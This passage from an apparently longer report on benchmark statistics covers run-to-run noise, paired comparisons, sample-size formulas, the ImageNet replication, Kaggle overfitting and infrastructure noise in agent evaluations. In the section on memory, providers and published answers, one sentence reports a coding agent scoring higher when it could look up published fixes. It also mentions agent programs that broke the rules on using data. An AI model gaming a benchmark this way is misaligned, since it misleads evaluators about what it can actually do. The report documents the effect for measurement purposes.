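The standard deviation is also surprisingly high, since the usual formula gives a standard error of only 4.7 points for 95 tasks, even if the tasks change between runs. Some of the luck may have affected whole runs at once, although 23 runs are too few to be sure.

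In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) repeated each configuration 30 times on six benchmarks, which ranged from arithmetic puzzles to sonnet writing. They tested ten reasoning strategies (procedures such as sampling several answers and taking a vote) on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and tested 12 models with a plain prompt. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the leading strategy beat its closest rival in 77% of run-by-run comparisons, and the leading model did so in 88%.

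The researchers also looked for ways to reduce the variation. Temperature zero, clearer prompts and longer reasoning didn't help, but a better evaluator did. Some strategies score their own partial solutions to decide which to pursue. In Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, a program can check those partial solutions exactly. When the researchers replaced the model's guesses with exact checks, scores rose and varied less between runs.

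In their breakdown of the variance in scores on individual questions, repeat effects account for only 1.2% among strategies and 0.6% among models. These small figures don't show that a narrow lead would hold up if repeated, because they cover only whole runs that went well or badly. Luck on individual questions is part of the unexplained remainder, which is about a quarter of the total variance.

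Ratings from programming contests are even less stable. AI developers sometimes report the rating a model would have earned on Codeforces, a website that holds such contests and rates the entrants. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) assembled 37 past contests and used eight of them for a repeat-run test, with five models attempting the same problems three times.

MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1832 on the first run, 1503 on the second and 1483 on the third. DeepSeek v3.1's rose from 1365 on the first run to 1580 on the third. MiniMax-M2 led DeepSeek v3.1 by 467 points on the first run and trailed it by 97 on the third. Kimi K2 stayed between 1919 and 1948 and was ahead of both throughout.

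With only eight contests, a single problem can noticeably change a model's average rating. In one difficult contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem on one run and none on another. This changed its rating for that contest by 1,348 points, enough to move an eight-contest average by about 169 points.

Most rankings do not change this much. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up software, reports three rounds of results for eight agents. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, and only close neighbors swapped places. The leader averaged 35.8% and the runner-up 29.7%, and the leader's worst round beat the runner-up's best. The third and fourth agents averaged 26.2% and 25.6%, and they changed places in the third round. The argument for declaring a tie therefore applies to close neighbors, not to whole leaderboards.

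### The chance that a lead survives

Most published comparisons include only one run of each system, so an evaluator has to estimate the chance of a reversal from those runs alone. In a new hypothetical example, system A solves 71.2% of 500 tasks and system B solves 70.0%. Both systems solve 316 of the tasks, A alone solves 40, B alone solves 34, and neither solves 110.

A paired comparison uses only the 74 tasks on which the systems differ. Give each task a value of +1 if only A solves it, −1 if only B does and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the gap, g, which is 6/500, or 1.2 points. Its standard error is

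s = √((40 + 34)/500 − 0.012²) ÷ √500 = 0.0172

or about 1.7 points. If A and B had attempted separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error would have been 2.9 points. Pairing reduces it because the 426 tasks on which the systems had the same result say nothing about which is better.

Now suppose both systems attempt 500 new tasks of the same kind, and the evaluator had no view beforehand about the size of the gap. The chance that A is ahead again is

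Φ(g ÷ (s√2)) = Φ(1.2 ÷ 2.43) = 69%

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The √2 appears because the first result and the re-run both contain noise. The chance of a reversal is therefore about 31%. (About 3% of re-runs would be exact ties, which the formula divides between the two outcomes.) The chance that A's long-run average really is higher is Φ(g/s), or about 76%. On the same 500 tasks, A would keep its lead more often than 69% of the time, because only the run noise would be new.

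An evaluator who knows how much comparable systems tend to differ can include that knowledge:

chance of a reversal = 1 − Φ(r·g ÷ (s√(1 + r)))

Here r is the reliability of observed gaps, meaning the share of their variance that is not noise. Setting r to 1 gives the first formula. If r is 0.5, A's chance of leading again falls from 69% to about 61%, because regression shrinks the expected gap toward zero.

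One re-run seldom shows which model is better. If A and B were equally good, whichever won first would still win the re-run half the time, so a second win for A is weak evidence that it is better. A loss would be weak evidence too. The evaluator should pool the two sets of tasks instead of replacing the first result with the second. Pooling would reduce the standard error from 1.7 points to 1.2, which is still as large as the original gap.

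### Which systems could be the best

The leader of a long table also has to be compared with more than the runner-up. Twenty systems may be close behind, and any of them could be better. An error bar around each score doesn't account for this, because it describes only one system.

Statisticians use a method called multiple comparisons with the best to list every system that could plausibly be the best one. A simple version has four steps:

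1. Redraw the tasks at random as Xu and colleagues do, but draw as many as the benchmark contains.
2. For every pair of systems, measure how far the gap on the drawn tasks is from the gap on the full benchmark. Record the largest of these errors.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and find the margin that the largest error stays within in 95% of the draws.
4. List every system that trails the leader by no more than that margin.

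If the draws represent the noise well, the list will include the truly best system about 95% of the time or more. The margin has to cover the largest gap that noise creates between any two systems in the table, so it is wider than the margin for two systems chosen in advance. The full method narrows it somewhat by comparing each system only with the best one.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* applies the method to data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of language models. When the researchers redrew the prompts, the reported winner was truly the best model 0% to 58% of the time. The 95% lists contained 8 to 35 models.

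If 20 models are within a tenth of a point of each other, the reported winner will usually not be the best of them, but someone who chooses it loses at most a tenth of a point. The low percentages are therefore a strong reason not to call a particular model the best, but a much weaker reason not to use it.

### How much data a narrow gap needs

The number of tasks needed to separate two systems depends on the size of the gap and on how often the systems disagree. The usual standard has two parts. If the systems are equal, the test should declare a difference no more than 5% of the time. If a gap of the stated size is real, the test should detect it 80% of the time, a figure known as its power. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of tasks for a paired comparison as

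N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ ÷ gap)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the +1, 0 and −1 values. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For A and B, σ is about 0.385 and the gap is 0.012, so N is about 8,000. With only 500 tasks, a true gap of 1.2 points would be detected about 11% of the time. The smallest gap that 500 tasks could detect with 80% power is about 4.8 points.

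Kotawala applied this standard to 40 pairwise comparisons of five small open-weight models on four benchmarks. Eleven did not meet it, including all seven with a gap of two points or less. Every gap of more than five points met it. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacently ranked models did not meet the standard. That number rose to six when he accounted for the tendency of questions on the same subject to favor the same model.

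The size of a gap can be misleading by itself, because a larger gap can take more questions to detect than a smaller one. On MMLU-Pro, the first and second models were 1.18 points apart, and about 1,700 questions would have been enough to detect that gap. The fifth and sixth were 1.88 points apart, but detecting that gap would have taken about 5,800 questions. The top two models got mostly the same questions right, which left little noise in the difference between them.

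A lead that barely reaches statistical significance is still a narrow one. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning with 10,042 questions, two models were 0.46 points apart. If the models were equally good, the probability of a gap at least that large would be 4.9% by one standard test and 5.4% by another. If the true gap were exactly 0.46 points, a re-run on new questions would be significant only about half the time.

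If the question is only which system does better on the existing tasks, an evaluator can keep the tasks and add runs. Bjarnason and colleagues give the number of runs for each system as

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × run-to-run standard deviation ÷ gap)²

The table shows the results for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their experiment.

| True gap (points) | Runs of each system, deviation 0.7 | Deviation 1.5 | Deviation 1.8 |
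|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine runs of each system are therefore enough for a two-point gap at the median standard deviation. The formula assumes that the evaluator knows the standard deviation, which can't be estimated from a single run, and that scores follow a bell curve. Eleven of the 12 configurations passed a test for a bell curve, but with ten runs such a test can easily miss departures from one.

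If ReasonBENCH scores follow a bell curve, the strategy that won 77% of single-run contests has an average about one standard deviation above its rival's. By the same formula, detecting that gap reliably takes about 16 runs of each strategy, so the experiment's 30 runs were enough to establish a lead that a single run would often have missed.

A company that tests agents on only one job of its own may need many more runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each resulting program on a million flights the agents had not seen. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that resolving the differences between agents would take about 39 to 113 runs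 of each.

A larger model had a better average by seven standard errors, but the smaller model won 28% of single-run comparisons.

### Objections to calling it a tie

An obvious objection is that repeated runs take a lot of computing time. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialized processor) for 80 runs of their two self-hosted models, or about 44 per run. At that rate, detecting a one-point gap with 36 runs of each of two systems would take more than 3,000 GPU-hours. They acknowledge that this is hard on academic groups but argue that poorly informed decisions cost more in the long run. That is plausible for a company choosing a system it will use for years, but much less so for a researcher comparing ten minor variants.

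Extra runs also have diminishing returns for predicting how systems will do on new tasks. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, estimates that on 99 programming problems, repetition could narrow the error bars for performance on new problems by at most 23%.

Evaluators can save money by stopping early when the gap turns out to be large. But if they keep re-running two systems until one has a significant lead, even equal systems will eventually appear to differ. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) offers a method that stays valid however often someone checks the results. With it, an evaluator can stop testing a model once it is clear, for example, whether the model belongs in the top three. In Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, though, a similar guarantee roughly doubled the number of questions needed to resolve a given gap. Stopping early therefore saves money mainly when systems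 are far apart, since close pairs still need many questions.

Another objection is that calling the result a tie throws away useful information. There is about a 76% chance that A is better than B, so someone choosing between them at equal price and speed should choose A. This is correct, but a 76% chance is not high enough to justify announcing that A is better.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka similarly distinguish ranking agents from getting good work out of them. Three runs were too few to rank the agents reliably, but keeping the best program from three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules on using the data, reliably gave a better program than a single attempt.

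The word "tie" can also mislead, because failing to find a difference is not evidence that two systems are equal. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) gives an example from tests of add-ons meant to make agents more reliable. With 60 tasks, a difference is significant only if at least six tasks change in the same direction and none change in the other, so an observed improvement smaller than ten points can't be significant. The test would miss an add-on that truly fixed 5% of tasks about 92% of the time, and a reader who took "no significant difference" to mean "no difference" would discard it.

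Kotawala calls such pairs unresolved, which is more accurate than calling them tied. In the example of A and B, the 95% interval for the gap runs from B ahead by 2.2 points to A ahead by 4.6. To claim that the systems are practically equal, an evaluator would have to choose a margin in advance and show that the gap lies within it. If the margin were one point and the systems really were equal, this would take about 12,700 tasks for 80% power, more than the 8,000 needed to detect A's lead.

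## The case that narrow results mostly hold, and that scores drop because the test changed

Lowering a winner's score and calling a narrow lead a tie both depend on estimates of how much luck could have affected the score. People who think narrow results mostly hold argue that re-running a real evaluation seldom changes the resulting decision. They also argue that large drops in score usually come from changes to the test or the conditions of the run, such as harder questions or less computer memory. Both claims have good evidence, but most of it comes from systems whose scores were far apart.

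### Grading a coding agent's old work again

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, checked whether grading old patches again would give the same verdicts. They used the published records of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own coding agent and tests the new versions on up to 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The records contain each patch (the code change the agent proposed) and whether it passed the tests, both for the full program and for two reduced variants, one without self-improvement and one without open-ended exploration.

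The researchers picked the 15 agent versions that mattered most to the final rankings, which had 1,929 recorded results in total. They ran the tests on every stored patch six times, three with four processors and three with a quarter of one, to check whether slow machines caused failures.

Only two of the 1,929 patches got mixed verdicts across the three runs at full speed, and both were attempts at the same problem. Another 23 (1.19%) got the same verdict in all six runs, but that verdict differed from the recorded one. Ding and colleagues traced 16 of these mismatches to changed conditions. In seven cases, the benchmark's maintainers had since dropped a test from the list that a patch must pass. In nine, the tests needed a web page, and the re-runs had no internet access. The remaining seven mismatches, all on one problem from the Django web framework, had no known cause and disappeared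 when a coauthor repeated the exercise on another machine.

None of this changed the rankings. The program's best version had solved 100 of 200 problems and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change for them to tie. The full program also stayed ahead of its two variants, whose best versions had solved 23 of 59 problems and 14 of 60.

This stability is due largely to the wide margins and partly to luck. Seven changed verdicts in the right places could have put the second-placed variant ahead of the full program, and 23 verdicts did change. But 22 of the changes were to the full program's verdicts and none were to the second-placed variant's, and the gains and losses of the program's two best versions canceled out. Ding and colleagues knew the margins before they began and warn that their result does not apply to close decisions.

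Suppose two systems each attempt 500 problems and 1.19% of the verdicts change, or about six per system. If the changes fall on different problems for each system and go in either direction at random, the gap between the systems typically shifts by three or four problems. That is more than system A's two-problem lead over system B in the report's first example.

The study also leaves out most of the run noise, which comes from agents writing different code on each attempt. The agents wrote no new patches, so the study measures only the noise from the grader and the computing environment. In the study, 0.1% of patches had mixed results, compared with more than a third of the problems when Bjarnason and colleagues had one agent attempt the same benchmark five times.

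A second experiment by Ding and colleagues found no problem, but its sample was too small to rule one out. The grading software for SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, has an option that blocks internet access, which could fail a correct patch that needs to download a software package. The researchers replayed 281 accepted patches with the option on, and none failed. But the option made no difference to the setup for 222 of them, so only 59 patches tested its effect. If each patch had a 4.95% chance of failing, all 59 would still pass about 5% of the time (0.9505⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out the 3% failure rate they had set out to test for would have taken 99 passes. They describe the risk as unresolved.

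They also found that giving the grader only the software packages that the reference solution needs does reverse some verdicts. On tasks they had picked because trouble was likely, six of 15 previously accepted patches failed in all three runs under this setting. All six passed again once the researchers supplied the packages those patches used.

### Five runs on particle-physics tasks

Singh and Vempati (2026) asked models for new answers in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*. Their benchmark has 28 tasks in which a model writes or checks input for particle-physics software, and a fixed program marks the result. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and a separate pass or fail. They ran ten systems five times each on the same tasks.

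The average scores varied little between runs, with a mean standard deviation of 0.0126, or 1.3 percentage points. In 231 of the 280 combinations of system and task (82.5%), the system passed all five runs or failed all five. The systems' scores in the main results ranged from 0.603 to 0.813. If they were spread evenly over that range, the reliability r for a re-run on the same tasks would be above 0.95.

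Partial credit makes the scores look steadier than the pass/fail verdicts. The number of tasks passed had an average standard deviation of 0.94, or 3.4% of the 28 tasks, and the same system's best and worst runs could differ by three passes. If two systems varied this much and one passed one more task on average, the better system would still tie or lose in about 35% of single-run comparisons.

The top of the full 42-entry table is about that close. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed 20 tasks, and GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss 120B passed 19 each, but GPT-4.1 had the highest average score. Singh and Vempati call these three a leading group and advise against ranking systems that are only one or two passes apart.

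### A new test for old image classifiers

The best-known evidence that model rankings stay much the same on a new test comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs, and for most of the 2010s researchers compared their models on the same 50,000 test images. Many suspected that the models had adapted to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

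All the models did worse, most of them by 11 to 14 points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. Luck in the choice of new images was too small to explain it, because a score on 10,000 images has a 95% margin of error of about one point. If the models had adapted to the old images, the later, higher-scoring models should have dropped most, since their developers had tuned them on those images for longest. Instead they dropped less, because each point gained on the old test came with about 1.11 points on the new one. The remaining possibility was that the new images were harder.

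Regression to the mean in the models' own scores doesn't explain the drop either. The weakest model's score also fell, from 21.2% to 15.0%, whereas regression alone would have raised it.

Two further experiments supported the idea that the test had changed. In one, the researchers drew five sets of 50,000 images from ImageNet's training data and retrained a standard model, ResNet-50, five times, leaving out one set each time. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. On the sets left out, which came from the same collection as the original test, the model scored between 92.55% and 92.62%, within about a tenth of a point of its 92.5% on that test. It scored 84.7% on the new test.

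The other experiment changed how strictly the researchers chose images from their pool of candidates from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. They had paid at least ten people per image to select the photographs that matched a given label. The share who selected an image is its selection frequency, and a low value suggests a confusing picture. The main test matched ImageNet's distribution of selection frequencies. A second test used only images with a frequency of at least 70%, and the models scored 3.2 points below their original average. A third used the images with the highest frequencies, and the models scored 2.1 points above that average. Changing this one rule moved the average by about 14 points between the main test and the third.

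### Why the new images were harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why matching the selection frequencies did not make the new test as easy as the old one. Each frequency was a noisy measurement based on ten people, and the researchers who built the new test had used it to select images, so it regressed to the mean.

The two sets of images regressed toward different averages. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images for quality, but the Flickr candidates were a rougher mixture. If eight of ten people pick a Flickr image, chance has probably raised that result, and the image's true selection frequency is likely to be lower than 80%. An ImageNet image with the same result comes from a better group, so its true frequency is probably higher than the Flickr image's. Pairing the two matches their measured frequencies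 but leaves the Flickr image harder to recognize.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and the coins in the other are fair. If you flip each coin ten times, about one in a thousand of the fair coins will land heads every time. Those coins match the rigged ones on this record, but another ten flips would tell them apart.

Their simplest model gives the size of the effect. If n people judge each image, then

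average of the matched images = r × ImageNet's average + (1 − r) × the candidates' average

where r = n/(n + α + β). The constants α and β describe how the candidates' true frequencies are spread, and a larger sum means less spread. This r is the reliability of the frequencies among the candidates, as in Kelley's equation. Suppose, as an illustration, that α and β are both 2, so that the candidates average 50% and ImageNet averages 60%. With ten judges, r is 10/14, and the "matched" images average only 57%.

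To check this on the real images, Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 fresh judgments of each one. The new images had a slightly higher average selection frequency than ImageNet's in the data that Recht and colleagues had used for matching (73% to 71%), but a lower one in the fresh judgments (80.7% to 85.2%). Both rates rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers more strictly. The original data showed the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five judges per image instead of ten, the models' drop grew from 12 points to 14.

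Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how the models would have scored if the true frequencies had matched. The average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5, so the noisy matching explained about 70% of the original drop. Two simpler methods left drops of 5.7 and 4.6 points, but the researchers argue that both correct too little. They could not tell how much of the remaining drop came from other differences between the images and how much from adaptation to the old test.

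The correction also weakens one of the original arguments. The slope of the line fell to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so there is no longer good evidence that gains on the old test came with larger gains on the new one. The gains still seem to have been about equal, which is enough to count against heavy adaptation to the old test by the later models.

Regression to the mean caused most of the best-known drop in benchmark scores. It affected the images' measured difficulty rather than the models' performance, so the test became harder. Benchmark makers can repeat this mistake whenever they replace old tasks with new ones matched on a noisy measure of difficulty.

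### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers another check on whether rankings hold on new data. During a competition, entrants see their scores on a public test set. The final ranking uses a private set, so an entrant who has merely adapted to the public data should place lower in it.

In a 2019 meta-analysis, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues looked across many competitions for overfitting, meaning adaptation to one set of data that doesn't carry over to another. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that they found the public ranking to be a remarkably good guide to the private one, even with thousands of teams competing. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise describes their result as little evidence of substantial overfitting.

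Later work supports the general pattern but adds exceptions. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* examined a related problem, in which tuning a model's settings to raise one score makes the model perform worse on new data. About 60% of the tuning runs showed no such harm, but the rest did. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of Kaggle's first 15 years, plots several competitions in which public and private scores differed widely.

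Nearly 2,000 people took part in a competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, and the leading scores were close. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the winner stayed first when the test data were redrawn, but the second and third entrants could have swapped places. The leader on the public test finished eighth. His team had been adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, which is the same kind of selection as best-of-N reporting.

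### Close pairs in a wide field

A stable ranking is weak evidence about the order of any two models with close scores, as the ImageNet results show. The table lists the five models that scored highest on the original test. The top four are two versions each of PNASNet and NASNet.

| Model | Old score (%) | New score (%) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, TensorFlow version | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
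| PNASNet, PyTorch version | 82.7 | 72.1 | 2 | 4 |
| NASNet, TensorFlow version | 82.7 | 72.2 | 3 | 2 |
| NASNet, PyTorch version | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| SENet | 81.3 | 70.5 | 5 | 5 |

The top four models had been within 0.4 points of each other, and all of them changed places. The original winner came third, and the model that had been fourth came first. The fifth model, which had been 1.2 points behind the fourth, stayed fifth.

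Recht and colleagues list 67 models, which make 2,211 pairs, and only 39 (under 2%) changed order on the new test. But 18 of the 66 pairs of neighbors in the original ranking (27%) changed order. No two models more than 0.8 points apart on the old test swapped places. The ranking as a whole was stable because the scores were spread widely, from 21% to 83%.

Most benchmarks for AI agents are also far smaller than ImageNet. If an evaluator tests two systems on 500 tasks and then on 500 new ones, the change in the gap between their scores is nearly six times as noisy as in this comparison of 50,000 images with 10,000. If the systems disagreed on individual tasks about as often as these models did, systems four or five points apart could switch order. This rough estimate is close to the 4.8-point gap that an evaluator could reliably detect with 500 tasks in the earlier example.

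The evidence justifies accepting many results without a re-run. A company choosing between systems ten points apart on 500 tasks can usually skip the re-run if it trusts the test. The reversal at the top of ImageNet also mattered little, because the old winner scored within 0.1 points of the best model on the new images. But a claim to first place depends on the order of the closest pair, and roughly a quarter of the closest pairs did not keep their order.

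### Memory, providers and published answers

Even with the same tasks, a re-run on different computers can change the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks by typing commands to a computer. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks, with the same agent software, at six resource settings that ranged from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit.

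When the recommended resource limits were strictly enforced, 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors, often because a task briefly exceeded its memory limit and the system shut it down. The error rate was 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Scores did not change significantly between strict enforcement and three times the recommended resources, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the resources and no limit, scores rose by almost 4 points, although the error rate fell by only another 1.6 points. In total, the model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

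According to Anthropic, generous limits let an agent use methods that are otherwise impossible. On one statistics task, some models first install many standard software packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the computer runs out before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. Changing the memory limit can therefore help one model without helping another, which could determine which ranks higher when their scores are close.

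The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score rose by 1.54 points with five times the usual memory, which is still more than the gap between many adjacent models on a leaderboard. The effect went in the same direction for several of Anthropic's own models, but the company did not rigorously test other developers' models.

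Other changes in test conditions can affect scores just as much. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, says the biggest source of evaluation errors is faults at the companies that host the models, which may refuse requests during busy periods or cut answers short. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post by Jain at the coding-software company Cursor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% on SWE-bench Pro once the agent could no longer look up the published fixes.

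Contamination includes access to the answers and the presence of test problems in a model's training data. Like regression to the mean, it can make a high score fall on a later test. But contamination raises the long-run average rather than reflecting luck, so shrinkage toward a group's mean does not correct for it. It also inflates a score whether or not the score was selected for being high. A strict memory limit and a grader that always rejects a valid format also shift the long-run average regardless of selection, but they lower it.

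Differences in conditions are most likely to mislead when each developer reports a score from its own computers. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads below three points on agentic coding tests until the developers have documented and matched their setups. The three-point threshold is a judgment based on a few experiments, but the reasoning is sound, because moderate differences in resources moved the Terminal-Bench score by almost 2 points, and sampling error adds to that.

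## What a re-run draws afresh, and how to measure the regression

Much of the disagreement about narrow results comes from comparing different kinds of re-run. A re-run can expose only the noise that it redraws. Grading old patches again, as Ding and colleagues did, redraws the noise from the grader and the computer. Having agents attempt the same problems again, as Bjarnason and colleagues did, redraws all of the run noise. Only new tasks, such as the new images that Recht and colleagues collected, redraw the task-sampling noise. A score can therefore repeat closely on the same tasks and still be too high.

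*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks in two sessions, with four attempts per task in each session. It succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in the first session and 97 in the second, a difference of 1.2 points. The agent failed all eight attempts at 83 of the tasks and succeeded in all eight at 10. The researchers estimated from the variation within tasks that a session's score has a standard deviation of about 1 point. On 128 new tasks of the same kind, it would be about 3 points. If the original tasks happened to suit the agent, they raised both sessions' scores equally, and running more sessions on the same tasks would not reveal this.

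Task-sampling noise doesn't matter if the tasks on the benchmark are the only ones anyone cares about. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions. The tasks on most benchmarks are a sample meant to measure some wider ability, so a developer who re-runs the same tasks still hasn't checked how much of the score was due to luck in which tasks were chosen.

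### The two parts of the variance

If a system attempts each of N tasks R times, the variance of its average score is

(between-task variance + within-task variance ÷ R) ÷ N

Each task has its own success rate, p, the share of attempts the system would get right in the long run. The between-task variance is the variance of p over all the tasks the benchmark could have included. The within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p), which is zero for a task the system always or never solves and largest when p is 0.5. More runs per task reduce only the within-task contribution to the score's variance, while more tasks reduce both contributions. If the same N tasks are re-run R times each, the score varies between re-runs only by the within-task variance divided by N × R.

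For the small coding agent, the between-task variance was about 0.10 and the within-task variance about 0.05. With 128 tasks and four runs of each, the formula gives a standard error of 3 points for new tasks. The within-task part alone gives 1 point for a re-run on the same tasks.

With a single run, the two parts add up to m(1 − m), where m is the system's long-run average over all such tasks, so the simple standard error at the start of this report covers both kinds of luck but can't separate them. For example, two systems could both average 50% on 500 tasks, one by always solving the same half and never the rest, and the other by having a 50% chance on every task. On new tasks, both scores would have a standard error of 2.2 points. If the same tasks were re-run, the first system's score would stay the same, while the second's would still vary by 2.2 points. A same-task re-run would therefore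 make the first score look far more trustworthy, even though both would vary equally on a new benchmark.

Two runs are enough for a rough estimate of the split. If a model solves a task with probability p, two attempts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the within-task variance is half the share of tasks on which the runs disagree. If two runs disagree on 50 of 500 tasks, the within-task variance is 0.05, and the run noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

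A common mistake is to count all N × R results as independent. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on detecting small losses of quality, illustrates the problem with a model that gives the same answers on every run. Repeating the benchmark then adds no information, but a test that counts each copy as new evidence can make any lead look as significant as you like. Even *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which gives the correct decomposition, also prints the formula that pools all the results.

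They use the decomposition to show how to allocate a fixed number of attempts. If the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, 400 attempts spread over 100 tasks have a standard error 68% lower than 400 attempts on 10 tasks. Adding new tasks is therefore better than repeating existing ones, until new tasks run out or become too expensive to write.

### A quarter of the variance on LeetCode

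Zhou's team measured both parts on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises with an automatic judge. In March 2026 they took the 100 most recent free problems and later dropped one because a batch of requests for it returned nothing. They ran 16 models on the remaining 99 problems, five times with each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 judged runs.

For the median model, the within-task variance was 0.34 times the between-task variance. Unlimited repetition would therefore divide the variance of a single-run score by 1.34 and narrow its error bar by 1 − 1/√1.34, or 14%. For Gemini 3 Flash, which varied most, the ratio was 0.71 and the narrowing 23%. (These figures leave out two models that ran under inconsistent settings.)

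The same ratio gives the share of luck that re-running the same tasks would redraw. Run noise makes up 0.34/1.34, or about a quarter, of the variance in the median model's single-run score. The other three-quarters comes from the choice of problems. Averaging five runs reduces run noise to about 6% of the variance, so a sixth run would make little difference.

GPT-4.1 averaged 59.6% over five runs of 99 problems with the more detailed prompt. The 95% interval for that average is about 18 points wide for new problems of the same kind, but only 4 points wide for re-runs on the same problems. Pooling all 495 results gives an interval of about 9 points, which is too narrow for new problems and too wide for the same ones. When the team resampled both problems and runs, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking could not be separated at the 95% level, even with five runs.

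Repetition can still be worth paying for if new problems are expensive. The team's formula for the best number of runs is

√(within-task variance × cost of a problem ÷ (between-task variance × cost of an attempt))

With their estimates, repeating becomes worthwhile once adding a new problem takes the resources of more than about 3.5 attempts, and five runs is the best choice if it takes those of about 88. They think the better reason to run two or three times is to measure the run noise, which can't be estimated from a single run.

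These results come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than in most studies of repeated sampling. Higher temperatures would probably produce more run noise. The problems were also unusually clear-cut for these models, which on average passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of them. Some of the measured run noise comes from the judge, which can give identical code different verdicts because of its time limit.

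### Agent tests have more run noise

Agents take many steps and use outside tools, so two attempts have more chances to diverge. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test that requires web searches, files and calculation. *IDE-Bench* (2026) reports a similar breakdown for agents that work in a code editor. The table shows these results beside the LeetCode figure. The SWE-bench Verified figure is a rough calculation from ten runs by Bjarnason and colleagues.

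| Test | System | Run noise as a share of single-run variance |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, easiest level | GPT-5 with search | 23% |
| LeetCode problems | Median model | 26% |
| IDE-Bench | Qwen3 Coder | 34% |
| The 128 coding tasks | Small coding agent | 34% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | about 50% |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o with search | 70% |

For GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, unlimited re-runs would narrow the error bar by about 45%, three times the median on LeetCode. That level has only 26 questions, and GPT-4o averaged 6.6% on them, so the estimate depends on occasional successes. GPT-5 averaged 44.2% on the same questions, and run noise made up 37% of its variance. Evaluators therefore can't assume that run noise makes up a quarter of the variance for agents, as it did on LeetCode.

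A steady total can hide many changed results, because gains and losses cancel. A stable average is therefore little help in judging whether a system can do a particular task. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that five runs of one coding agent had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point index, although 16 of the 32 test cases passed on some runs and failed on others. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) tests the grader alone by having a model judge the same saved answers twice. The total moved by about a point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), which tests agents that operate scientific software, reports one case in which the total had a standard deviation of 5.5 points and the results on 59% of the questions changed between repeats.

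The variance formula also assumes that attempts are independent given each task's success rate. A slow server or a harsh grader can violate this assumption by affecting a whole run. This adds variance that only more runs, not more tasks, can average out. Such effects may explain why scores in the 23 runs by Vaghasiya and colleagues varied more than they would if attempts were independent. If the measured spread is accurate, run-wide effects had a standard deviation of at least 2.6 points.

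### The overdispersion model

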